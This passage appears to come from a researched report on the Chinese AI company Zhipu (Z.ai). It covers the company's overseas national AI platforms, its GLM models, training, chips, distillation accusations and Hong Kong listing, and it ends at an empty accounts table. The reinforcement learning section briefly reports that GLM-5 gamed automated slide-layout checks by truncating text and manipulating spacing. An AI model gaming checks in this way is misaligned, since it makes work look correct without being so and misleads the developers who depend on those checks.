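Some of these plans seem to have worked out. Pandaily's *Zhipu Advances Malaysia’s Sovereign AI Initiative* (2026) reported that by 1 January 2026 Zhipu had announced that Malaysia's national platform was running, along with a training laboratory called the Z·UM AI Lab. "UM" commonly stands for Universiti Malaya, so this is very likely the laboratory from the 2024 agreements. The platform runs on Zhipu's open models, which the company adapted for Malay, English and Chinese. It is meant for government offices, businesses, researchers and students.

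The Malaysian platform is Zhipu's best-documented national project abroad, but the evidence comes from Zhipu's own announcement. Pandaily doesn't name a ministry that ordered the platform or a company that operates it, and it doesn't give the price. "National" could mean that the Malaysian government commissioned the system, that it approved it, or only that people across the country can use it. It is unclear how many people were using it by late 2026.

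Zhipu's accounts offer some independent support, and they are better evidence of a sale than a memorandum. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu recorded 17.9 million yuan (about $2.5 million) in revenue from a Malaysian telecoms company for an installation. It records such revenue only once a system is accepted, so someone in Malaysia had accepted a working system by June 2025, at least six months before Zhipu announced the national platform. That system could have been an early version of the platform or a separate one for the telecoms company.

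Malaysia has AI suppliers besides Zhipu. In 2025 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched ILMU, a model that handles text, speech and images. YTL Power International's *YTL AI Labs Launches ILMU* (2025) describes it as built entirely in Malaysia, with Universiti Malaya. The university also worked on Zhipu's project. Bernama, the national news agency, reported that a deputy minister attended the launch in May 2025 of an AI infrastructure project based on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

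Two Malaysian government agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for communications, then signed a memorandum with IBM (2026) to explore work on sovereign AI and quantum computing. This is also only a plan, but unlike the announcement of Zhipu's platform, it identifies the public bodies involved.

#### Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam

OpenAI lists Singapore among the countries where Zhipu was offering its systems, and Zhipu has an office there. But Singapore is a common base for companies that sell across the region, so the office isn't evidence of a deal with its government.

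It's unclear what Lin's "innovation centres" in Indonesia and Vietnam do. Each could have engineers adapting GLM to the local language, or it could be a showroom with a few staff. Zhipu hasn't publicly connected either centre to a working national model.

OpenAI also described an alliance in which Zhipu would build national models with governments in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and other Belt and Road countries. It is unclear which governments joined, what they promised or whether any received a model through it.

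Some customers in the region can use GLM without a national project. Huawei's cloud business offers GLM-5 in several Asia-Pacific markets, alongside models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific*. The service is mainly for answering questions and writing code, and it includes a "local cloud" partnership in Malaysia. Huawei is therefore a possible partner for Zhipu's national systems, but it also competes with them by offering the same model.

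#### The Gulf and Kenya

The most specific claim about the Gulf is OpenAI's mention of a new "Content-Safety Lab" in Dubai, which it said Chinese sources confirmed. Judging by its name, the lab probably checks models' output for harmful or forbidden material. It might help Zhipu win customers in the Emirates, but checking a model's output is a much smaller job than building a national model.

Saudi Aramco's Prosperity7 fund bought shares in Zhipu, so the company could spend the money on research in Beijing as easily as on a data centre in Riyadh. For Saudi Arabia, OpenAI cited this money as a way to finance Zhipu's projects, but the investment isn't evidence of a Saudi national project.

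Kenya is the only African country OpenAI named. OpenAI said there was a concrete initiative there but gave no partner, date or purpose, so the initiative could be anything from a meeting with officials to a signed order.

#### Australia as a commercial alternative

GLM can run locally in a country without its government's involvement. SCX.ai, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, agreed to host Zhipu's latest models on its own machines and became Zhipu's preferred partner in Australia. It sells them alongside other developers' models, as Telecompaper's *SCX.ai partners with Z.ai to host GLM models on Australian infrastructure* reports. Customers can keep their data in Australia, and the Australian government isn't known to have paid anything or made any commitment to Zhipu.

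### How much money came from abroad

The Malaysian telecoms company accounted for 95% of Zhipu's overseas revenue in the first half of 2025:

17.9 ÷ 18.8 ≈ 0.95

All other customers outside mainland China spent about 0.9 million yuan, or roughly $125,000. That included any payments from the other six countries on OpenAI's list and from all of Zhipu's foreign API users. It would not include contracts that Zhipu had signed but not finished. Still, the accounts, which end five days after OpenAI's warning, show very little income from foreign governments, and possibly none unless the Malaysian company was buying on a government's behalf.

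Knowledge Atlas Technology gave no breakdown of its 2025 revenue by country because the revenue came "substantially" from customers in mainland China. In the same document, it reported business in 218 countries and regions. Both statements can be true, since one programmer's subscription is enough to add a country to the list. No customer provided more than 10% of revenue that year, so no foreign government can have paid Zhipu more than about 72 million yuan.

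The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* gives a rough upper limit on foreign governments' share of Zhipu's revenue in the following half-year. Even if they had bought every installation, they would have provided only 13.5% of revenue. Their actual share must have been far smaller, because Zhipu was still installing models for large companies and public institutions in China. The one gap in this estimate is revenue sharing, because the accounts might count Zhipu's share of a foreign platform's usage fees as API revenue.

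Zhipu launched a subscription for programmers in 2025 and sells it worldwide. By the time of the annual results, it had more than 242,000 paying developers, but it is unclear how many of them live outside China. If Zhipu's foreign revenue has grown much since 2025, most of the growth probably came from ordinary developers and companies, which accounted for nearly all of its new revenue.

### What a country gains

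The strongest argument for a local system is that no foreign company can switch it off. The South China Morning Post reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suddenly suspended access to its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US government order based on national security. Zhipu announced the full release of GLM-5.2 shortly afterwards. A ministry that relied on Anthropic's models would have had to find a replacement at once, while one running a GLM model on its own servers could have kept working.

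A local system also gives the country more control over its data. In September 2026 Zhipu said it would offer a "no data retention" option on its hosted platform, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). This suggests that Zhipu normally keeps at least some customer data for a time. Customers who choose the option must trust Zhipu to delete their requests. A government that runs its own servers can check where the data goes, if it has the engineers to do so.

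Governments also want skills and jobs. The university laboratory and the internships in Beijing could leave Malaysia with people who know how to train and run large models. Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026) reports that Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, made a similar argument in September 2026 when he welcomed Huawei's plan to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local partners over three years. These are a supplier's targets, so it would be better to count the graduates and the partners still in business in 2029.

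### What it risks

OpenAI's worry about lock-in is reasonable, even though the company has an interest in raising it. Once a government has trained its staff on one system and connected dozens of services to it, switching is slow and expensive. The hardware may be harder to replace than the model, because software tuned for Huawei's chips can need a lot of work before it runs well on Nvidia's. The government may then have to buy its next machines from Huawei too.

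But Zhipu's open models create less lock-in than a closed system would. If Malaysia fell out with Zhipu, the operator of Malaysia's platform could keep the models it already has and hire another company to improve them. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, so a country that built its services on those would have fewer options if the relationship ended. Malaysia's dealings with YTL, IBM and several Chinese companies suggest that working with Zhipu hasn't stopped it from considering other suppliers.

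A local data centre doesn't remove every security risk. If Zhipu's engineers maintain the system remotely, they may be able to see sensitive material or install a harmful update. A model trained to follow China's content rules may also avoid political subjects that are legal to discuss in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi. Further training can change this behaviour, but the buyer has to test for it first.

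China's proposed export restrictions could also delay a foreign government's access to new versions of GLM. The version already on its servers would keep working but fall further behind newer models over time.

A buyer can reduce these risks by keeping its own copy of the weights, controlling remote access and choosing machines that can run models from several developers. Malaysia's platform uses open models, so it probably has its own copy of the weights. Whether it has the other two protections depends on its hardware and maintenance contracts, which aren't public.

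## Open-weight GLM models and the Z.ai brand, 2025 and 2026

Zhipu had given models away before 2025, but GLM-130B's licence allowed only non-commercial research. On 14 April 2025 the company released GLM-4-Air-0414 and GLM-Z1-Air under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models if they keep the copyright notice. Chang and Li report that Zhipu declared 2025 the "Year of Open AI" and promised more such releases.

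Zhipu was largely reacting to DeepSeek, which had shown in January that a free Chinese model could compete with expensive American ones. Developers then had less reason to pay for a closed model from a lesser-known company. Chang and Li report that several other Chinese model developers delayed or rethought their products under the same pressure.

Releasing open weights costs Zhipu less revenue than it might seem, because its on-premises customers were also paying for installation and support, and few programmers own machines that can run hundreds of billions of parameters. Most programmers have to pay a company to run the model, and the risk for Zhipu is that they choose another company. Knowledge Atlas Technology presents GLM-5's integration by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent within 24 hours of its release as a success, but all three compete with Zhipu for customers.

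Zhipu adopted the name Z.ai abroad in July 2025, when it released GLM-4.5. The name is also the address of the company's chat website, and foreigners probably find it easier to remember and type than "Zhipu". It made the models' link to a company on the Entity List somewhat less obvious, though there's no evidence that this was the purpose. In 2026, the US government used the name "Z.AI" when it accused the company of copying American models.

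### The main releases

| Model | Released | Total parameters (active per token) | Weights | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | Open | Third on average across 12 benchmarks, in Zhipu's tests |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 106 billion (12 billion) | Open | Sixth in the same tests |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Open | Best open model on an independent index, close to Claude Opus 4.5 |
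| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | Probably about 745 billion | Open by late June | First Chinese model in the global top three on a major benchmark |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Probably about 745 billion | Open after a safety delay | Slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, behind it at exploiting them |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | About 750 billion | Planned | No published ranking |

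The sizes of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are inferred from *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026), which put Zhipu's existing base model at 745 billion parameters in November. The 750 billion figure for GLM-5.4 comes from *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026). Zhipu rounds GLM-5's 744 billion parameters to 750 billion in one passage of its technical report, so GLM-5.4 may be no bigger than GLM-5.

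Zhipu offered GLM-4.5's weights and its own hosted service together, but released GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers first. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Zhipu opened the model to all subscribers to its Coding Plan, which is for programmers, and said the API would follow after a safety assessment. The API opened nine days later, on 2 December. Zhipu also said it planned to release the weights "responsibly", but gave no date. Safety is a plausible reason for this order after GLM-5.3's hacking results, but giving subscribers early access also encourages people to subscribe.

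In February 2026, Zhipu raised Coding Plan prices by 30% and ended its discount for new subscribers. By the time of its annual results, its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. But GLM-5.4 costs the same as its predecessor, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's first flagship with a design the company calls a Loop Transformer. A language model normally passes each token once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. 罗 (2026) explains in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* that the new design runs a group of layers several times with the same parameters. For example, running 20 layers three times takes as much computation as running 60 separate layers, but the machine has to store only 20.

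Zhipu claims that looping makes GLM-5.4 as capable as a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. As 송 points out, the figures it published at the launch came from a test model with only 30 billion parameters, so they support the claim only weakly. GLM-5.5, which is about four times as large as the existing base model, may provide a better test. 吕 reported that Zhipu's management expected to release it in December 2026, though US restrictions on rented chips may delay it.

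### Mixture of experts

Zhipu's technical reports on its models, *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5*, both carry the names of Zhipu and Tsinghua University, so the company was still developing its main models with the university more than six years after leaving its laboratory.

Both models are mixtures of experts, like WuDao's largest model. In most of GLM-4.5's layers, the gate sends each token to eight of 160 experts, and one "shared" expert processes every token, so the model uses only 9% of its parameters for any one token. GLM-5, whose gate selects from 256 experts, uses about 5%. It has twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5 but uses only a quarter more for each token.

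If a gate keeps selecting the same few experts, the others learn almost nothing and the chips that hold the overused ones become overloaded. During most of GLM-4.5's training, the software therefore slightly raised the scores of underused experts and lowered those of overused ones.

Zhipu gave GLM-4.5 more but narrower layers than DeepSeek's V3 model, because models with more layers had reasoned better in its experiments. For GLM-5, it cut the number of layers from 92 to 80. The model's experts are spread over many chips, which have to exchange data at every layer, so fewer layers meant less time waiting for data.

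### Sparse attention

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. This is a serious problem for a coding agent that has to keep a large program in context.

GLM-5 uses sparse attention, a method Zhipu took from DeepSeek's published research. A small component called the indexer first scores every earlier token, using little computation. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which at the end of a 200,000-token text is about 1% of the earlier tokens. Total computation falls by much less than 99%, because the indexer still has to score every token. Zhipu says the method cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long texts.

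Zhipu first trained GLM-5 with full attention, then spent 1,000 steps preparing the indexer, and finally trained the model on another 20 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention. DeepSeek had used about 944 billion tokens for the same conversion.

The method performed nearly as well as full attention and sometimes better. On texts of about 128,000 tokens, the score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one question-answering test but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another that requires combining several facts. Zhipu calls the method "lossless by construction", which is a little too strong given the second result. A simpler method, in which half the layers use only the most recent tokens, did far worse. In a smaller GLM model, it cut the score on a long-text test from 75.3 to 44.9, even after further training.

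### Reinforcement learning with Slime

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug four times, and only the third version passes the tests. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. Each attempt then counts in training according to

reward − average reward

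The third attempt gets +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. For GLM-5's mathematics and science training, Zhipu therefore chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

Coding tasks add a scheduling problem. One attempt might take two minutes and another two hours, and if the training chips wait for the slowest, they stand idle most of the time. Slime is the open-source software Zhipu wrote to organise the work. For agent tasks it divides the chips into two groups:

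1. One group runs the current model on many tasks at once and puts finished attempts in a shared store.
2. When enough attempts have arrived, the other group uses them to adjust the parameters.
3. After a set number of adjustments, the training group sends the new parameters to the first group, which carries on working.

The drawback is that some attempts are out of date, because a long task may begin under one version of the model and finish several versions later. Zhipu discards attempts that started too many versions ago. In the rest, it ignores any token whose probability under the current model differs too much from its probability when it was generated.

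Sparse attention caused a less obvious problem because the fast software for picking the 2,048 tokens didn't always pick the same ones twice. The two groups of chips could therefore be working with different tokens from the same text, and GLM-5's performance collapsed after only a few training steps. Zhipu fixed this with a slightly slower program that always makes the same choice.

To train GLM-5 on coding, Zhipu built more than 10,000 test environments from real software projects in nine programming languages. It also trained the model to make presentation slides. GLM-5 gamed the automatic layout checks by cutting off text that didn't fit or manipulating the spacing, and Zhipu had to close these loopholes. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%.

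### How close GLM-5 came to American models

| Test | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 77.8% | 73.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: working on a command line | 56.2% | 41.0% | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions, without tools | 30.5% | 24.8% | 28.4% | 35.4% |
| Vending-Bench 2: final balance of a simulated business | $4,432 | $2,377 | $4,967 | $3,591 |
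| Zhipu's test of linked coding tasks | 52.3% | 43.0% | 61.6% | Not given |

These results, from the paper *GLM-5*, support Zhipu's description of the model as "comparable" to the two American models, though it trails Opus 4.5 on four of the five tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave GLM-5 a score of 50 on its general index, up from 42 for GLM-4.7. GLM-5 was the first open model to reach 50.

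The gap was wider on long jobs. When Zhipu had models build websites with Vue, a common programming framework, GLM-5 met 77.1% of the requirements and Opus 4.5 met 74.3%. But GLM-5 met every requirement in only 32.7% of the projects, compared with 46.9% for Opus 4.5. The share of fully correct projects matters more to a customer who wants a working website. Zhipu used an Anthropic model to judge the projects and found that its judgments agreed with those of human experts on 94% of a sample of 130 requirements.

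### Which chips train and run the models

It is unclear which chips trained GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, but the software suggests that at least some were Nvidia's. Slime uses Megatron, a training program from Nvidia, and Zhipu tested token-selection code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, during GLM-5's reinforcement learning. This isn't proof, because some Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA programs.

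The amount of computing is easier to estimate. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token, and Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion operations per second in practice, so this training would take about 100 days on 2,000 of them. The estimate excludes reinforcement learning and failed experiments. With 760 H100s, roughly the most a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese customers without a US licence, the same training would take almost nine months.

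Zhipu probably rents most of its chips. Its capital expenditure, which includes equipment, fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, even as its research spending rose by 45% and its models grew. The company says its direct costs tripled mainly because of fees for computing services. Its accounts don't show how much of this computing used Nvidia chips or how much took place outside China.

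The chips that run finished models are better documented. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to chips from seven Chinese suppliers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. To fit the model on a single Huawei server, it compressed the experts to four bits per parameter and most of the rest to eight. The compressed version needs around 0.4 terabytes, compared with about 1.5 for the parameters alone at the usual sixteen bits.

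Zhipu says one Chinese server then performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters", but it doesn't name the foreign chip. A server normally contains several processors, so if a whole Chinese server only matches two foreign ones, each Chinese chip is probably weaker. Still, by August 2026 Zhipu had a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips in service, so they were good enough to serve customers on a large scale.

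They were not enough to meet demand. Knowledge Atlas Technology dates the shortage of computing power to February 2026 and attributes it to agent programs such as OpenClaw, which use far more tokens than a person chatting. A new Zhipu subscription for these agents gained 400,000 subscribers in 20 days in March.

Zhipu has since considered designing its own chip. The Information reported that the company had made preliminary inquiries with several Chinese design firms about a processor for running GLM models, but hadn't chosen a firm. The three people who described the plan blamed rising demand and US export controls for the shortage of computing power. A custom chip could make Zhipu's service cheaper, but new chips usually take years to develop, and Zhipu would still have to find a factory to make it.

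### Was the US listing harmless?

Zhipu's progress supports its prediction that being added to the Entity List would have no material effect on its business. It released GLM-4.5 six months after the listing, and in June 2026 GLM-5.2 ranked higher globally on a major benchmark than any earlier Chinese model had. These results would be hard to explain if the listing had left Zhipu with far less computing power than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

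The computing shortage is the best evidence against the prediction. But export controls on advanced chips apply to every Chinese developer, and the listing adds only a few obstacles. One is that Zhipu can't benefit from the case-by-case reviews of H200 exports that began in January 2026, a month before its shortage. The listing may have made that shortage worse, though it is unclear how many H200s Zhipu's unlisted rivals have received.

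Adapting each model to seven kinds of chip also takes engineers' time, and Zhipu might have spent less time on this if it could buy freely from Nvidia. So the listing probably raised Zhipu's costs somewhat without visibly harming its models.

Zhipu's prediction was more convincing than its stated reason for confidence, which was that it controlled its core technology from end to end. GLM-5 relies on DeepSeek's attention method, Slime is built partly on Nvidia's software, and Zhipu used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to help select training problems. The Entity List doesn't stop Zhipu from using published research and open-source programs, and this protected the company more than its independence did.

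### Developers abroad and their data

Foreign programmers mostly use GLM to write and fix code. Shen quotes Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, who had used GLM-5.2 "all day" and called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver". The timing helped, as Zhipu made the model available a day after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5.

Developers can subscribe to the Coding Plan or pay for Zhipu's API. They can also avoid Zhipu's servers by downloading the weights or using Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to many companies' models. 第一财经 reported in October 2026 that Bedrock had added GLM-5.3 and that Zhipu would receive a share of the revenue based on use. The Entity List doesn't prevent such a deal, even though an American company is paying a listed one.

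The number of developers on Zhipu's platform worldwide passed 10 million in November 2026, up from 4 million registered users in March. The total is a poor measure of regular use, since many people register just to try a model.

Developers who use Zhipu's own service send it their prompts, and often their source code. In September 2026, Zhipu announced a "no data retention" option, under which it won't store a customer's inputs or the model's outputs after processing a request. China Daily calls this one of the strictest arrangements among major Chinese providers. It could matter most to banks and software companies, whose security rules may forbid services that keep their data.

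Requests made under the option still pass through Zhipu's machines, and it is unclear whether it covers Coding Plan subscribers. A downloaded model is safer for code that must not reach a Chinese company. Deleting everything also makes it harder for Zhipu to investigate misuse, which matters because its models are good at hacking.

### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused Zhipu and five other Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. Distillation is a normal technique. Zhipu used it openly in the last stage of training GLM-5, with earlier versions of GLM-5 as the teachers, to recover skills the model had partly lost during training. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

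In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe companies using grey-market resellers to get around American developers' bans on Chinese users. Teams also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and switched routes when one was blocked. Besides Z.ai, the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun.

The agencies treat Zhipu much more briefly than DeepSeek or Moonshot. They write that by mid-2026 "Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens" from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the company-level detail "unusually specific", but the agencies published no account records or samples about Zhipu that outsiders could check. Anthropic had separately linked Zhipu to suspected distillation of its Claude models.

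OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two months after GLM-5 came out, so GPT-5.5's answers can't have contributed to GLM-4.5 or GLM-5. If the agencies' accusation is right, the data could have helped GLM-5.2 or later models.

A few billion tokens from the alleged copying would be only about 0.01% of the text used to train GLM-5, but they could equal the amount used in an entire fine-tuning stage. In that stage, which follows the main training, developers train the model on a much smaller set of good answers. Zhipu used millions of examples to fine-tune GLM-4.5. Two million examples of 2,000 tokens each would come to 4 billion tokens.

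Zhipu's reports neither confirm nor rule out the accusation. For GLM-5, Zhipu used GPT-5.2 to check whether problems were solvable, which doesn't require training on GPT-5.2's answers. For GLM-4.5, it trained on examples of tool use written by "existing" language models. It didn't name those models, and they may have been its own.

The agencies also wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying that officials ordered or paid for the copying, and the agencies didn't link it to any particular contact between Zhipu and the government.

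It is unclear whether Zhipu itself has responded. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to hold back Chinese companies. An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that public evidence contradicted the claim that distillation was "the core" of these companies' work. He pointed to their savings through better model design and more efficient use of chips. GLM-5's technical report supports this point, but a company can do original engineering and also copy a competitor's answers.

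The US government had threatened in July to impose sanctions over distillation, according to 财新网's *美国情报机构及FBI称中国6家AI公司蒸馏* (2026). Another Entity List designation would change little for Zhipu, which is already on the list. The agencies' advice to developers could affect it more. They recommended that American developers subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A company that copied those answers might then train its next model on bad data without noticing.

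## The Hong Kong listing of January 2026 and what the prospectus disclosed

Zhipu first prepared to list in mainland China. On 26 March 2025 it became a joint stock company, the legal form it needed to sell shares to the public. In April it registered with the Beijing office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) for the "tutoring" that mainland rules require before a listing, in which a brokerage trains the company's managers in their legal duties and checks its accounts and controls.

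Less than three months later, on 3 July, Zhipu filed with the CSRC to list in Hong Kong, as mainland companies must do before they list abroad. The CSRC confirmed on 15 December that the filing was complete, so Beijing had more than five months in which to stop the listing.

Zhipu may have switched to save time, because its investors would regain the right to make it buy back their shares if the listing application failed or took more than a year. The company valued this obligation at 10.07 billion yuan at the end of 2025, more than four times its 2.26 billion yuan in cash.

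### Chapter 18C

To list on the Hong Kong exchange's main board under its ordinary rules, a company needs a record of profits, positive cash flow from its business, or revenue of at least HK$500 million in its latest audited year. Zhipu had neither profits nor positive cash flow, and its 2024 revenue of 312.4 million yuan was worth only about HK$344 million.

The exchange introduced Chapter 18C of its listing rules in 2023 as a separate route for "specialist technology companies" in fields such as AI, chips and new energy. A company with revenue of at least HK$250 million counts as "commercial". A company with less revenue, or none, can also list but needs a higher market value. Both kinds must spend heavily on research and already have backing from experienced outside investors.

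Zhipu listed as a commercial company, which required a market value of at least HK$6 billion, according to the prospectus. According to etnet, Zhipu was worth HK$51.16 billion at the offer price. This was about 150 times its 2024 revenue, so investors were paying almost entirely for expected growth.

### The offer

From 30 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, Zhipu offered 37,419,500 new H shares at a fixed price of HK$116.20. It initially set aside 5% of them for the Hong Kong public and the rest for institutions and other investors outside the United States.

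Members of the public applied for about 1,159 times the shares set aside for them. At the offer price, those applications were worth roughly HK$250 billion, five times the value of the whole company. These figures exaggerate real demand, because people who expect to receive only a few shares often apply for far more than they want, sometimes with borrowed money. The multiple was also high because the public portion was small, at about HK$217 million.

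Cornerstone investors took 68.63% of the offer. A cornerstone investor agrees before the sale to buy at the offer price, gets a guaranteed allocation, and normally promises to keep the shares for six months.

37,419,500 × 68.63% ≈ 25.7 million shares

That left about 11.7 million shares for everyone else, or 2.7% of the company. Earlier shareholders couldn't sell yet either, because Chinese company law makes them wait a year after a listing. With so few shares to trade, even moderate demand could push the price up sharply. The shares closed only about 13% above the offer price on the first day, 8 January, and rose much more later.

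Reports differ on how much Zhipu raised because the banks underwriting the share sale had an option to buy another 5,612,900 shares at the same price.

37,419,500 × HK$116.20 ≈ HK$4.35 billion

(37,419,500 + 5,612,900) × HK$116.20 ≈ HK$5.00 billion

Knowledge Atlas Technology later reported gross proceeds of HK$5.00 billion, so the underwriters must have used the whole option.

### State-linked cornerstone investors and Tsinghua's stake

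The exchange doesn't normally let existing shareholders or their close associates buy shares in an offering without its consent. Three cornerstone investors needed that consent, so Zhipu had to disclose who was behind them.

The clearest state-linked investor was a fund named Qizhi. The firm that runs it is controlled by Beijing Financial Holdings, which the city government owns. Another fund, financed mainly by the city-owned Beijing Energy Group, supplied 31% of Qizhi's money. In its application to the exchange, Zhipu treated Qizhi as a close associate of three Beijing city and district funds that already held shares, because government bodies in Beijing ultimately control them all. Those three funds held 5.3% before the offering, so Beijing's stake was larger than any single entry in the shareholder register suggests.

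The second, a fund managed by JinYi Capital, invested money from the Tsinghua University Education Foundation, which pays for research, buildings and scholarships at the university. Because Tsinghua is a public university, this investor also had a link to the state, though a weaker one than Qizhi's. The third, Luster, needed consent only because its parent company already held Zhipu shares.

A trading arm of CICC, the state-controlled investment bank that sponsored the listing, was also a cornerstone investor. It bought shares to cover contracts with clients of Gaoyi, a Chinese fund manager. Those clients take the gains and losses, so the purchase is weak evidence of state investment.

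Zhipu's request for consent also shows that Tsinghua University's asset management company wholly owns Huakong Technology Transfer, which held 12% of Zhipu when it was founded. The public university therefore owned part of Zhipu from the start, and it still held shares through Huakong in late December 2025. If Huakong kept its entire founding stake, state-linked investors held about 24% of Zhipu just before the offering.

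The state-linked investors together held almost as much as the 25% of votes that Liu Debing controlled. The new shares reduced their holding to roughly 22% and his to roughly 23%, before counting what Qizhi and the Tsinghua foundation bought. Liu may therefore no longer have been able to outvote all the state-linked investors on his own, though his agreement with the other founders still gave their group 30.2% of the votes.

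### How the US investment rule applied

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, covers American investment in Chinese advanced chips, quantum technology and certain AI systems (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2024, *Outbound Investment Control Regime Goes Live*). It prohibits some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others.

For Zhipu's offering, the rule worked in five steps:

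1. The buyer has to be a "US person". This includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.
2. The company has to be a "covered foreign person". Kirkland (2025), a law firm, explains that this category includes companies organised in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao that work in the targeted technologies. Americans can't avoid the rule by investing through an offshore fund.
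3. The company's work determines whether the investment is prohibited or only has to be reported. Zhipu's lawyers concluded that its AI work fell into the second group.
4. The Entity List then changes the result. If a company does work that would normally require only a notice but is on that list, the rule prohibits the investment.
5. An exception covers publicly traded securities. Once the H shares were trading, Americans could buy them without even notifying the Treasury.

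The fourth step is one of the clearest effects of the US designation. For an AI developer, the dividing line in the third step depends partly on how much computation it uses in training. Above 10²⁵ operations, the rule prohibits the investment whether or not the company is on the Entity List. GLM-5, which Zhipu released a month after listing, used roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations in its main training, so even that model was probably below the line. If Zhipu had not been on the Entity List, Americans could probably have bought shares in the offering and reported the purchase afterwards.

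Knowledge Atlas Technology had announced by 19 December 2025 that nobody could offer or sell its shares to anyone who met either of two definitions of a US person. One definition comes from the securities rules that companies routinely follow when they sell shares outside the United States, and the other comes from the Treasury's investment rule.

The notice also names the five banks coordinating the sale, all of which belong to mainland Chinese financial groups. The absence of American banks is consistent with the rule, because an American underwriter that receives shares before trading begins could itself be making a prohibited investment. But some Hong Kong offerings use only Chinese banks for ordinary commercial reasons.

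#### New guidance a week before the sale

On 23 December, the Treasury published guidance that eased the ban. According to *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, an American could sign a binding agreement to buy shares before a listing, as long as the shares were publicly traded by the time the investor acquired them.

Zhipu still kept Americans out of the offering, possibly because of the timetable in Hong Kong. Its share certificates became valid at 8:00 a.m. on 8 January and trading began at 9:00, so buyers in the offering owned their shares for an hour before the market opened. The Treasury might have treated an American buyer as having acquired the shares too early. Zhipu also had little reason to take that risk, since it had more than enough other buyers.

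The same guidance matters more for sales after the listing.

| What an American wants to buy | Position under the rule and the December guidance |
|---|---|
| Unlisted Zhipu shares from an early investor | Prohibited |
| Shares in the January offering | Prohibited, according to Zhipu's lawyers |
| H shares on the exchange | Allowed |
| New H shares in a later sale | Allowed if they have the same identifier and rights as those already trading |
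| Bonds convertible into H shares | Allowed, even if the bonds themselves don't trade |

The exception covers only investors without special powers over the company. Debevoise reports that the Treasury now accepts a right to nominate a director if every shareholder of a similar size has it, but still does not accept a right to appoint one. The distinction matters for Chinese companies because Chinese law can give nomination rights to investors with as little as 1% of the shares.

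The ban therefore kept American money out of the offering but didn't permanently cut Zhipu off from American investors. Americans who buy existing shares on the exchange pay the seller, not Zhipu, but Zhipu can receive American money directly by issuing new H shares that match the old ones. The rule most restricts companies that have not listed yet.

#### The law of December 2025

Congress also passed a law on outbound investment in December 2025, as part of the annual defence act, but it didn't change the rules that applied when Zhipu listed. The Treasury explained in the December guidance that its existing rule remained in effect, according to Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026). The law provides for new regulations, so the Treasury could still narrow or widen the exception.

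### Four years of accounts

All figures are in millions of yuan. The computing row covers only computing for research.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
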